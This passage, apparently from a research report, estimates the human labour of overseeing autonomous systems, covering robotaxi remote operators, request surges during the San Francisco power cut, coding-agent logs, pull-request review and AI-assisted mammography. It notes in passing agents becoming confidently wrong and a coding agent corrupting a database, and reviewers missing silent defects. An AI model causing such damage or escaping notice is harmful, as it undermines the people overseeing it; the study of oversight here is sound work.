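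Waymo's paid time per request is three times that in the running example, where the wide version of the organisation employs 24 reviewers for 100,000 tasks a week, or about 35 seconds of paid time per task. Waymo's typical request takes only seconds, but the company has to cover nights and weekends because a car stopped in traffic can't wait until morning. A software agent that can pause safely overnight may need much less cover, while one that runs a live service could need about as much as a robotaxi.

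### What the companies withheld

All seven companies declined to disclose how often people intervene to help their vehicles. Aurora replied only that the frequency varies. May Mobility argued that its rate was changing too quickly to predict future rates and that companies don't measure it in a standard way. Waymo called the figures trade secrets that would show competitors how fast its engineering was progressing. It also treated its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, although the totals it published the same day are enough to estimate it.

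May Mobility's concern about comparability is reasonable, because one company might count every request, including those the car resolves itself, while another counts only those an operator answers. At Waymo, the first count would be several times the second. Companies could avoid this problem by reporting operator hours per thousand miles and the share of those hours spent on the longest 1% of cases. Neither number depends much on how a company counts requests that end in a second or two. The companies seem to have the data, since Aurora records every session from the moment an operator opens the software, and Motional measures how long its operators take to connect and to resolve each request.

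### Recovery crews

The operator counts leave out everyone who goes to the vehicle. If Motional's remote staff can't resolve a situation, the vehicle stays safely stopped and the company may send nearby field workers. Waymo's Event Response Team coordinates towing, but the company's count of 70 doesn't include the tow crew. Waymo describes its remote operators as a relatively small part of the staff who support its fleet.

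Much of that other work isn't oversight. For *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a Waymo depot worker about looking after the cars. A good deal of that job is cleaning, which a human driver's taxi needs too. Recovering a car that couldn't determine how to continue is different, because the need arises from a limit of the agent and a person has to resolve it. Under the running example's definition, a recovery crew's hours count as handling time.

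Field crews could change the answer considerably. If Waymo's operators spend 20% of their on-duty time on cases, that is about 2,350 hours a week. If one ride in 1,000 needed a recovery that took two hours of field work, the crews would add 800 hours, a quarter of the new total. At one ride in 300, they would add about 2,700 hours, more than the remote operators' own work. These rates are hypothetical, but they show that recoveries most riders would never experience could still account for most of the labour. California's new reports on immobilised vehicles should help establish the real rate in that state.

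Software agents also have the equivalent of recovery crews. When a coding agent corrupts a database, the reviewer who notices may spend five minutes on the case before handing it to an engineer who spends two days restoring the data. A log of only the reviewer's time would record this as a five-minute case. To measure the full handling time, an organisation would have to link each escalation to any repair work that follows, including work by other departments.

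## When many agents need help at once

A robotaxi operator answers a typical request in seconds. But on 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco produced so many of these short requests that Waymo's operators fell behind, and cars stood at intersections waiting for answers. The number of spare reviewers an organisation needs could depend more on surges like this, where one cause makes many agents ask for help at once, than on any single hard case.

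### The San Francisco power cut

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first ask a remote operator to confirm they can go. Waymo had added these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages, according to its blog post three days later, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

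In a filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) described how the queue grew. The first signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm requests rose far above their usual volume, operators took longer to answer, and some cars blocked intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm, but the streets didn't clear quickly. The city reported in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) that complaints peaked between 6 and 8 pm.

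Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a hearing summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both reported this as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but the figure counts stops, about two per car, and includes some ordinary traffic delays. After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself.

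Waymo declined to tell the city how long most of the stops lasted, so only the company and its regulator know. At two minutes each, they add up to at least 53 hours. The city recorded some of the worst delays, including an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late and a public transit vehicle that lost 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One call took 53 minutes, a third of the total.

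The total work may have been modest. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a one-minute confirmation, the confirmations would have taken 117 hours of work, which 70 operators (the number Waymo reported two months later) could handle in under two hours. So the requests probably came close together, took longer than a minute, or went to only some of the operators because Waymo certifies each one for particular kinds of request. Poor connectivity may also have contributed. A Waymo spokesperson quoted by the website Gaslamp partly blamed the outage's effect on local connectivity, which extra operators couldn't have fixed.

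Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent software failure in the cars. That seems mostly right, although Waymo had also chosen how readily its cars would ask for confirmation.

The surge also produced some hard cases. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two more, though the city counted at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars. If each of the 64 retrievals took an hour of field work and each of the other stops took a minute of an operator's time, the retrievals would account for about 70% of the labour, even though short requests caused most of the stops.

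Stopped cars can also block each other. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators might have to free particular cars first. If operators answered requests in order of arrival, they could waste time on cars that still had no room to move.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer confirmation requests. One decision can then replace hundreds of separate answers. If a specialist needs half an hour to confirm the outage and mark the area, the surge becomes one moderately hard case. But a mistake in marking the area affects every car in it.

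Waymo told the city that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but gave no numbers. Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, told KQED that the support infrastructure was "adequate for the day-to-day" but inadequate for disasters.

### A stoppage in Wuhan and a ban in California

On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 80 to 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on main roads in Wuhan. According to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on a Chinese news site, the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which made them stop where they were. Several rear-end collisions followed. The police initially blamed a system fault, and Baidu had still not published the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

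One passenger's account, which FintecDaily repeats, suggests that the main problem was not a shortage of people to answer calls. The car's screen displayed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, so the passenger pressed the emergency button and reached an agent within seconds. The agent blamed a network fault and let the passenger get out, but the car stayed where it was. Another passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours, until the police came.

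If Baidu's operators had lost contact with the cars, adding more operators would not have helped, because someone would have had to go to each car. Every case in this surge may therefore have been a hard one. Ten crews spending half an hour on each car would need five hours to clear 100 cars. A draft Chinese national standard would require self-driving systems to cope on their own when communications or remote assistance fail.

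The incidents behind California's freeway ban were driving failures. Kelety reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November 2026. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The California DMV banned the cars from freeways on 11 November, citing repeated entries into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures.

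To lift the ban, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The DMV's stated conditions don't cover operators' response times. A car that fails to recognise a closure won't request help with it, even if operators are free. The three cars presumably ran the same software, so the shared cause is similar to the one in San Francisco, but the cost comes later, in investigations and engineering work.

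### Staffing for batches

The forecast by Hampshire and colleagues allowed for small clusters of requests. In a second paper from 2020, Andrew Daw, Hampshire and colleagues studied large batches. In the design they considered, a car that needs help creates a whole batch of tasks, because software simulates many situations the car might meet next and sends each to a different person. The same mathematics applies if many cars each send one request at the same moment. The researchers also mention data centres and disasters as other uses.

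Suppose every batch contains n requests, and an average of k batches arrive during one mean handling time. The workload is then n × k reviewers. If batches arrive independently, handling times are exponential and no request has to wait, the number of requests in progress has a standard deviation of

√(k × n(n + 1)/2)

For large n this is close to n × √(k/2), so it grows in proportion to the batch size. The square-root rule for single requests works because quiet moments for some agents offset busy moments for others, which can't happen among requests that arrive together.

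The table assumes that four batches arrive during one mean handling time, and that the organisation wants a margin of two standard deviations.

| Requests per batch | Workload | Spare reviewers, requests in batches | Spare reviewers, same requests arriving singly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 40 | 30 | 13 |
| 100 | 400 | 284 | 40 |

Here the total number of requests rises with the batch size. If the total stays fixed and the requests only become more bunched, the number of spare reviewers needed grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of the batch size. Requests arriving in groups of ten then need about 2.3 times as many spare reviewers as the same requests arriving one at a time.

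The normal approximation behind this margin works poorly when batches are rare, as power cuts are. The researchers therefore also proved a result that doesn't rely on it. They showed that as the batch size and the number of reviewers grow together, the queue comes to behave like water behind a dam. Each batch raises the level suddenly. With exponential handling times, the level then falls at a constant rate while every reviewer is busy, and more and more slowly once some are free. The ratio of reviewers needed to batch size depends on how often batches arrive and how quickly reviewers handle requests. It doesn't depend on the batch size itself, so doubling the batch size doubles the number of reviewers needed.

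Handling more frequent batches takes fewer operators than handling larger ones. In the researchers' calculation for the busiest hour, with one-minute tasks and all traffic driverless, Los Angeles has 2.1 times as much driving as Minneapolis but needs only 1.8 times as many operators. With batches of 100, Los Angeles needs about 2,150 operators and Minneapolis about 1,170. With batches of 200, both numbers double. These totals are high because the chance that all operators are busy must stay below one in a thousand.

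### 1,000 short requests or one long case

Suppose 70 reviewers are all free when 1,000 one-minute requests arrive at once. They clear 70 a minute, so the last 20 requests start after 14 minutes and finish after 15. The average wait for a reviewer is about 6.7 minutes. In total, the surge takes 16.7 hours of labour and causes 111 hours of waiting.

Suppose instead that a single case occupies one reviewer for three hours. The other 69 reviewers keep working, so hardly anyone waits unless the team was already near capacity. The surge takes between five and six times as much labour as the long case, but the difference in delay is far greater.

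Real teams also have other work. If ordinary requests keep the 70 reviewers busy 80% of the time, only the equivalent of 14 reviewers is left for the surge, and clearing it takes about 71 minutes. If one of the 70 is also stuck on a three-hour case, clearing the surge takes about 77 minutes. Even a team with no other work would need 500 reviewers to start every request within a minute.

A smaller organisation has fewer reviewers, but also fewer agents sending requests. With one reviewer and a surge of 14 requests, the ratio is about the same as before, and the surge again clears in about 14 minutes. A three-hour case, however, now occupies the whole team. Growth therefore protects an organisation against single hard cases much better than against surges, provided its agents still share the same weaknesses. For a fleet the size of Waymo's, ordinary requests arriving together probably affect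 how many remote operators are needed in reserve more than any one long case does. That may not be true of field crews or small groups of specialists.

The calculation assumes that waiting creates no new requests. But in San Francisco, stopped cars added to the congestion, which could have left other cars needing help. If every ten requests lead to five more, and those lead to others at the same rate, an initial 1,000 requests become 2,000 in total.

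### Software agents with a shared cause

An organisation's software agents often run on the same model and use the same services, so many can need help at once. In the running example, agents carry out 2,500 tasks an hour during a 40-hour week. Suppose a payment service fails for an hour and 40% of that hour's tasks produce an extra request for help. That makes 1,000 requests, or 33 hours of work at 2 minutes each. This adds less than 5% to the week's 739 hours of review, but the 24 reviewers in the wide version need about six hours to catch up because they have only about 5.5 reviewers' worth of spare capacity.

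Reviewers could avoid most of this work if they recognised the common cause early. Once somebody knows the payment service is down, a single instruction can pause every affected agent until the service is back. That won't work for an agent that can't safely wait, such as one that has locked a database other agents need.

A faulty update can cause a surge even when every outside service works. If a new version of a model becomes unsure about file deletions, every agent that uses it may start asking permission for them, and restoring the old version may be faster than answering all the requests. The surge could be worse if the automated check that settles easy cases failed, because all of those cases might then go to people. An update can also make agents confidently wrong, as with the cars in the construction closure, and reviewers would then see no surge until somebody discovered the damage.

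### How often surges happen

The San Francisco and Wuhan incidents show that mass stoppages can happen, but not how often. News coverage favours outages that go badly, and the smaller ones that Waymo's cars handled got far less attention. According to SFMTA, the hotline had problems before the December surge. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to it without getting an effective response.

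How often surges happen matters a great deal for staffing. Raising the number of people on duty from 70 to 500 around the clock would take about 3.8 million extra paid hours a year. If the surge of 1,000 requests came once a year, the extra staff would prevent about 100 hours of waiting. Some of that waiting could delay an ambulance, so the harm can't be measured in hours alone. Even so, changing what the cars request help with would be far cheaper than adding staff.

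California's new reports on immobilised cars should help show how often several get stuck at the same time. For software agents, an organisation can count its own surges in requests for help if it records when each request arrived and which model version and outside services the agent was using.

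## Usage logs and review records of software agents

Coding agents time-stamp every message, command and result, so their logs are much more detailed than anything the robotaxi companies have published. But the logs mostly cover the agent's work and seldom record when a person started and finished a review. Evidence about review effort comes instead from public records of code changes, interviews and a survey.

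### How long coding agents run

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy used two kinds of data. The first was a sample of nearly a million individual actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't link these actions into whole tasks. The second came from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow each session from beginning to end and time every turn. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it.

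The median turn stayed close to 45 seconds for months, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks that better models were only part of the reason and that users were also trusting the agent with more ambitious tasks.

If turn lengths are lognormal, these two percentiles determine the whole distribution. The 99.9th percentile is 60 times the median, and the natural logarithm of 60 is 4.09. On a bell curve, the 99.9th percentile lies 3.09 standard deviations above the middle, so s is 4.09/3.09, or about 1.3, which is between the narrow and wide spreads of the running example. The mean turn would last 108 seconds, and the longest 1% of turns would take about 16% of the running time. With the October figure of 25 minutes, s would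 be 1.1 and the share 12%. The near-doubling of the 99.9th percentile would therefore have raised the mean turn length by only about a quarter.

Later logs show a wider spread. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions that 43 developers ran between September 2025 and June 2026 with the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The median request took 38 seconds, the 90th percentile was 6.4 minutes and the 99th was 44 minutes. Both upper percentiles give an s of 1.8. A lognormal curve with that s has a mean of 3.3 minutes, but the actual mean was 4.3, so the longest requests must have run even longer than the curve predicts. If the other 99% fit the curve, the longest 1% took nearly half of all running time.

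Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* covers Claude Code use in spring 2026 among customers of Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering work. The 99.9th percentile turn length was 94 minutes, about twice Anthropic's figure. The report measures turns in whole minutes, with a minimum of one, so the true median may be lower and the spread wider than the table shows.

| Logs | Median | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | s, if lognormal | Running time taken by the longest 1% |
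|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, all interactive use, January 2026 | 45 seconds | – | 45 minutes | 1.3 | 16% |
| Claude Code, business customers, spring 2026 | 1 minute | 27 minutes | 94 minutes | 1.5 | 20% |
| Claude Code and Codex, 43 developers, to June 2026 | 38 seconds | 44 minutes | – | 1.8 | 30% or more |

OpenAI has also released some figures, though not run lengths for single requests. It reports that in May 2026 more than 70% of Codex users set it at least one task that would take a person over an hour. A model estimated those task lengths (Virtualization Review, 2026). Buteau summarises data on OpenAI's own staff. On 11 June 2026 the median employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours, and at the 99th percentile they ran for 71 hours, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. Nobody can watch that much work, so anyone at that level must be checking a small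 part of it or only the results.

### Why running time is not review time

All of these figures measure how long the agent ran. According to the University of Washington's *SyFI Trace Atlas*, a website for exploring the logs from the 43 developers, the time recorded for a request includes waits for tools but not the time the person spends afterwards.

A long run may contain nothing difficult. Jellyfish Research found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish, and another that only checked something every ten minutes. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, tools accounted for 60% of the response time. Only 4% of tool calls lasted more than a minute, but these took 85% of the tool time. Some of that time was spent waiting for a person, because a question to the user counts as a tool call that lasts until the user answers.

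The spread in review time depends on how review time grows with running time. If the two are proportional, the longest 1% of Claude Code turns would also take 16% of the review hours. If review time grows with the square root of running time, s halves and the share falls to about 5%. The logs don't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

Length probably matters more when a run fails. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error typically entered 18% of the way through, and the median distance from there to the visible symptom was 67% of the run. A reviewer who started at the symptom and worked backwards would therefore have to read most of the log. The study doesn't report reviewer hours because Claude read the logs. It also excluded seven logs that were too long to read in one pass, which may have been the hardest cases.

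### The gap before the next message

The logs show how long users took to send their next message. Among the 43 developers, the median gap was 1.4 minutes, the mean was 47 minutes and the 99th percentile was about 14 hours. The long gaps include meals, nights and other work, so the mean is useless as a measure of review time. The median is more informative because it puts a rough upper limit on typical review time. In half the cases, the developer took no more than 84 seconds to read the answer, decide what to do and type the next request, although they may have started reading while the agent was still working.

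That leaves little time for reading. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, found that Claude wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A few very long outputs may raise the average, and the two groups of users differ, but people probably move on without reading much of what the agent wrote.

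Developers may read an agent's output later. The median session in the 43 developers' logs contained a single request, so any review of the result took place outside the log. This leaves a serious gap in the logs if developers check most carefully at the end.

The logs contain one rough clue about step approvals. Zhu and colleagues compared the total time of 253,000 Codex tool calls with the time the tools spent running. The median difference was 0.13 seconds and the 99th percentile was 10 seconds. They suspect that approvals, by people or by software, explain the long differences. Their percentiles imply that the slowest 10% of calls account for at least 80% of the extra time. A small share of calls may therefore dominate the delay from approvals, although a ten-second delay doesn't suggest a hard case.

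### Approval and interruption

Users change how they supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also increased over a similar range, from 5% of turns for people with around ten sessions to about 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead step in when something looks wrong, but says they may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

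Users sometimes interrupt an agent that hasn't made a mistake. The most common reason for interrupting Claude was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, a 39% drop, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The hours spent on interventions could have fallen much less if the interventions that disappeared were the quick ones, as in the running example, where a tool settles the shortest 80% of cases.

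In the later Anthropic study, a typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions on average and sometimes over a hundred. Someone who checks the results once per turn therefore reviews about a tenth as many cases as someone who approves every action, but each case covers about ten times as much work. The agent took about five actions per prompt for users rated as novices at the task and about twelve for experts. The study excludes sessions that run without a user present, which Anthropic says make up a substantial share of activity.

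All of these approval rates predate the switch to automated checks in August 2026.

Counting interventions from raw logs can also overstate them. *TraceDance* (2026), which builds tests of agent behaviour from real sessions, found that the software around an agent often sends automatic reminders and instructions labelled as user messages. People wrote only 75% of the "user" messages in its Claude Code logs and 31% in those of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. A count that treated every "user" message as human oversight would be a third too high for Claude Code and more than three times the true figure for OpenClaw.

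### Pull requests from agents

When people approve fewer steps, more of the oversight has to happen after the work is finished. Anthropic says that business customers who use its automated check ship about 25% more pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which the project's maintainers can discuss, merge or reject. Public projects keep the whole discussion, so researchers can study how changes are reviewed without access to a company's records.

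*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) examines 33,707 pull requests that coding agents submitted to 2,807 public projects. Maintainers merged 28.3% of them within a minute. According to the paper, agents do well on narrow tasks that need no discussion but often struggle once a reviewer asks for changes.

The figure for instant merges reflects Codex more than agents in general. Codex submitted 21,799 of the pull requests, and 43% of those merged within a minute, compared with less than 1% for Claude, Devin and GitHub Copilot combined. The median instant merge changed 68 lines, too many to review carefully in a minute. Codex users may have already looked at the code inside Codex before submitting it, in which case the pull requests don't show the time those reviews took. Otherwise, people were merging code with almost no review.

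The study measures effort by adding up the reviews and comments on each pull request, including messages from bots, though leaving the bots out changed hardly any classifications. It labels the top fifth of pull requests "high cost". Every dataset has a top fifth, so this label doesn't show that effort is concentrated, and the study doesn't report what share of all comments the top fifth received. The study therefore assumes that its "expensive tail" is expensive in hours.

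The number of comments is also a doubtful measure of review work, since it probably reflects disagreement more than careful reading. A maintainer who spends two hours reading 2,000 lines and merges them without comment adds nothing to the count, while ten remarks about variable names might take five minutes.

Of 2,364 pull requests with human feedback, the study classed 3.8% as abandoned, meaning that maintainers rejected them after the agent had made no further changes for two weeks. Reviewing these produced no usable code, though it may have kept bad code out.

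### Can anyone predict the hard ones?

A team that could recognise demanding cases on arrival could send them straight to senior reviewers or ask the agent to split them up. Dao and colleagues trained a model to identify these cases from what is visible when an agent submits code, such as the number of changed lines and the file types. On later pull requests, the model had an AUC of 0.96, meaning a 96% chance of ranking a randomly chosen demanding pull request above a randomly chosen other one. The fifth of pull requests with the highest predicted effort included 69% of the demanding ones.

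In the running example, that would mean flagging 600 of the 3,000 weekly cases. If 600 cases really were high-cost, the flags would catch 414 of them, miss 186 and wrongly mark 186 others.

The model's AUC falls to 0.83 on projects it has never seen. The AUC for size alone falls from 0.93 to 0.65, which suggests that what counts as a demanding change depends a lot on the project. The researchers looked through the changes the model missed and found small ones that seemed safe but stalled because the agent couldn't deal with subjective feedback. Of the changes the model flagged, only 3.5% of those with 50 lines or fewer turned out to be high-cost, compared with 50% of those with 124 to 324 lines.

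Half a year later, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) reached a less hopeful conclusion from the same public dataset in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*. They tried to predict the number of comments and the time until merging for pull requests from both people and agents. Using information available at submission, their models explained 20% of the variance in comments and 12% of the variance in merging time, with typical errors of one comment and 24 hours, respectively. They think much of the remaining variance depends on who is available to review and on each project's habits.

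| | Dao and colleagues | Pansuriya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests from | Agents | Agents and people |
| Measure of effort | Reviews plus comments | Comments; hours until merging |
| Task | Pick out the top fifth | Predict the amount |
| Result | AUC of 0.96, or 0.83 on new projects | 20% and 12% of variance explained |

The merging times are an even worse measure of hours worked than the comments. Like the bug-fixing times, they are calendar time, and they exist only for merged pull requests, so one that a maintainer rejected after three days of argument has no merging time.

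The two results may be compatible. When a quantity has a heavy tail, a few extreme values make up most of its variance, so a model that gets those wrong explains little of the variance even if it ranks the cases well. In the running example with the wide spread, a model that predicted half of the variance in the logarithm of handling time would explain only 12% of the variance in handling time itself. It would still have an AUC of roughly 0.85 for picking out the longest fifth of cases, and the fifth it flagged would contain about 72% of the hours, compared with 88% for the fifth that actually took longest.

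So a team may be able to sort its cases usefully without being able to predict how long any of them will take. Sorting would help the team assign reviewers much more than it would help them promise a finishing time. This remains a hypothesis for review hours, because both studies predict other quantities.

### What developers do before and after a run

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, for about an hour each. The developers described work that neither logs nor pull requests capture. The researchers sorted what the developers did into four kinds of work: setting limits and instructions in advance, planning jointly with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result.

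The first two belong in the cost of oversight, but a record of handling times would not include them. One developer kept revising the agent's file of standing instructions and called it the most important asset. Others spent time breaking tasks into small pieces that they could test separately, much as the coaches in the CESAW projects kept tasks small. This should shorten the longest reviews, but it adds work beforehand. An organisation that counted only the reviews would therefore overestimate the saving.

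How closely developers reviewed code depended heavily on its purpose. One developer working on part of a larger system said, "I read every single line," because colleagues relied on them to know how the code worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Two changes of the same length could therefore take very different amounts of time to review, which may be one reason models given only the code predict effort poorly.

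Small requests could also be slow. One developer who wanted to adjust something like a font size spent quite a while working out how the code was organised, because they hadn't written it. Another found that when an agent went off course, correcting it partway didn't work and it was better to stop, rewrite the instructions and start over. Some developers took an unusually long run as a sign of trouble, so long runs may get closer review even when nothing is wrong.

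The developers kept reviews manageable with shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, or taking passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Such shortcuts would make a log of review times look lighter-tailed while leaving some errors in place.

Interviews like these can show that a kind of work exists and why people do it, but not how long it takes or how common it is. Most of the 17 interviewees were heavy users, and the agents they described are now more than a year old.

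### A survey of 86 deployed systems

Coding may be a poor guide to other uses of agents, because software is unusually easy to test. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of uses in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they surveyed people who build agents and kept the answers about 86 systems in use or being piloted, in fields such as finance, technology and corporate services. They also interviewed the teams behind 20 deployments.

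Of the 60 systems with data on step counts, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. The teams had limited the number of steps to make the agents reliable. Oversight of such agents probably consists of many small checks, and the step limit also limits how much work each check has to cover. The step limit doesn't directly limit the reviewer's time, since a five-step insurance case can still need an afternoon of medical judgement.

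Human evaluation was also the main way of judging quality, used by 74% of 31 systems. A model served as a judge in 52%, and many systems used both. With so few answers, the true share using human evaluation among similar systems could be anywhere from about 59% to 89%. The question covered testing during development as well as checks on live work, so the figures don't measure how many cases reach a reviewer each day.

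In the interviews, every team that used a model as a judge also used human review. In at least two deployments, experts reviewed the outputs the judge was unsure about, plus a random sample of those it was confident about. The random sample is valuable because it can reveal hard cases that nobody flagged. If those teams also timed the reviews, they could estimate how heavy the tail of review times is in each group.

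The survey included no question about reviewer hours. Its respondents came mostly from the researchers' professional networks and from events for people who build agents. The researchers warn against reading the percentages as fixed rates. Agents have also improved a lot since 2025, so the typical number of steps may be higher now.

The study's findings on delay will probably stay accurate for longer, because they depend more on the work than on the model. Two-thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 deployments covered by interviews could run without anyone waiting for the answer. Some processed requests in overnight batches. If a case takes a reviewer four hours and holds up an overnight batch, the delay might add little to the cost of the reviewer's time. The voice agents in the study have to reply at the speed of conversation, so even a two-minute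 check would be too slow for them.

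## Trials and simulations of people reviewing AI output

Logs and surveys record how people already review, so they give little idea of what a different arrangement would cost. Experiments can compare arrangements directly. The strongest is the MASAI trial in Sweden's breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every examination. In the trial, AI chose which examinations needed only one reader.

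### A randomised trial in breast screening

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammography screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, software scored each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas in the images. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. About 90% of the examinations in the AI group had a single reader.

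*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported that the AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings and that its radiologists found 29% more cancers per woman screened. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the final results, which cover interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

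| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and it did. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, with the same specificity. Because the software both sorted the examinations and highlighted suspicious areas, the trial can't show which of these produced the extra detections.

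The 44% cut in readings may not have cut hours by the same share. The trial's researchers, quoted by Springer Medicine on the interim results, said that "the actual time saved was not measured". They assumed 50 readings an hour and calculated that the AI group had saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work. At the same rate, the full trial would have saved about 970 hours.

The eliminated readings were second readings of low-risk examinations, which are probably quicker than average. Suppose 90% of examinations are low-risk and a high-risk one takes 1.7 times as long to read. Dropping the second reading of low-risk examinations then cuts the number of readings by 45% but reading time by 42%. If a high-risk examination took ten times as long, the time saving would be 24%. The remaining readings might also have slowed down, since a radiologist who knows that nobody else will look may take more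 care. They would have to take 79% longer on average to cancel the saving, which seems unlikely.

The count also leaves out the 83 extra recalls, although that difference could be due to chance. At two hours of staff time each, they would take 166 of the 970 hours.

### Reading times in Germany

A German study did measure reading time. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 119 radiologists who could choose whether to use AI for each examination. The software tagged 59% of the examinations in the AI group as normal. For the most suspicious ones, it displayed an alert only if the radiologist had found nothing wrong. The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds for untagged ones and 99 seconds for those with an alert.

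These handling times, among the few published for people working with AI, suggest a moderately heavy tail. Examinations tagged normal took 39 seconds on average, 2.4 times the median. If the times were lognormal, s would be about 1.3, the same as for Claude Code's running times in January 2026, and the longest 1% of readings would take 16% of the total time. The true spread may be narrower, because interruptions, such as a phone call while an examination is open, can add minutes to a recorded time and raise the average.

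Less than 1% of examinations had an alert. If the mean reading time for these examinations was also 2.4 times the median, they took about 4% of the total reading time. Reading them was well worth the time, because the alerts led to 204 of the 1,679 cancer diagnoses in the AI group.

Group discussions could matter more. When either reader found something suspicious, both readers met with a senior radiologist, which happened for 12% of the women in the AI group. The study doesn't report how long these conferences took. For every 1,000 women, the two readings would take about 28 hours in total at the measured averages. Conferences of two minutes each would add 12 hours of staff time. If they lasted five minutes, they would add 31 hours, and more than half of the total time would go to conferences on 12% of the women.

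Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would happen if nobody read the examinations tagged normal. They reported that workload would fall by 56.7%, which is the share of examinations with that tag. Based on their reading times, though, reading hours would fall by about 43%.

Some radiologists in this comparison used the AI software mainly for examinations tagged normal and switched to another program for the rest, so the readings timed in the other categories may be unrepresentative. It is also unclear whether radiologists read the examinations tagged normal faster because they were easier or because the tag reassured them. A laboratory comparison that *ESR Essentials* cites found that AI support had almost no effect on reading time (146 seconds against 149).

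### Confident reviewers and silent defects

In breast screening, follow-up eventually reveals many of the errors, but to find out what reviewers miss in an agent's work, researchers usually have to plant the errors themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave each of 36 people six short Python tasks and a coding agent to do them. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in two others, and had a silent defect that the checks didn't catch in the last two. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

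Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. For 34 of the 43 they didn't fix, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

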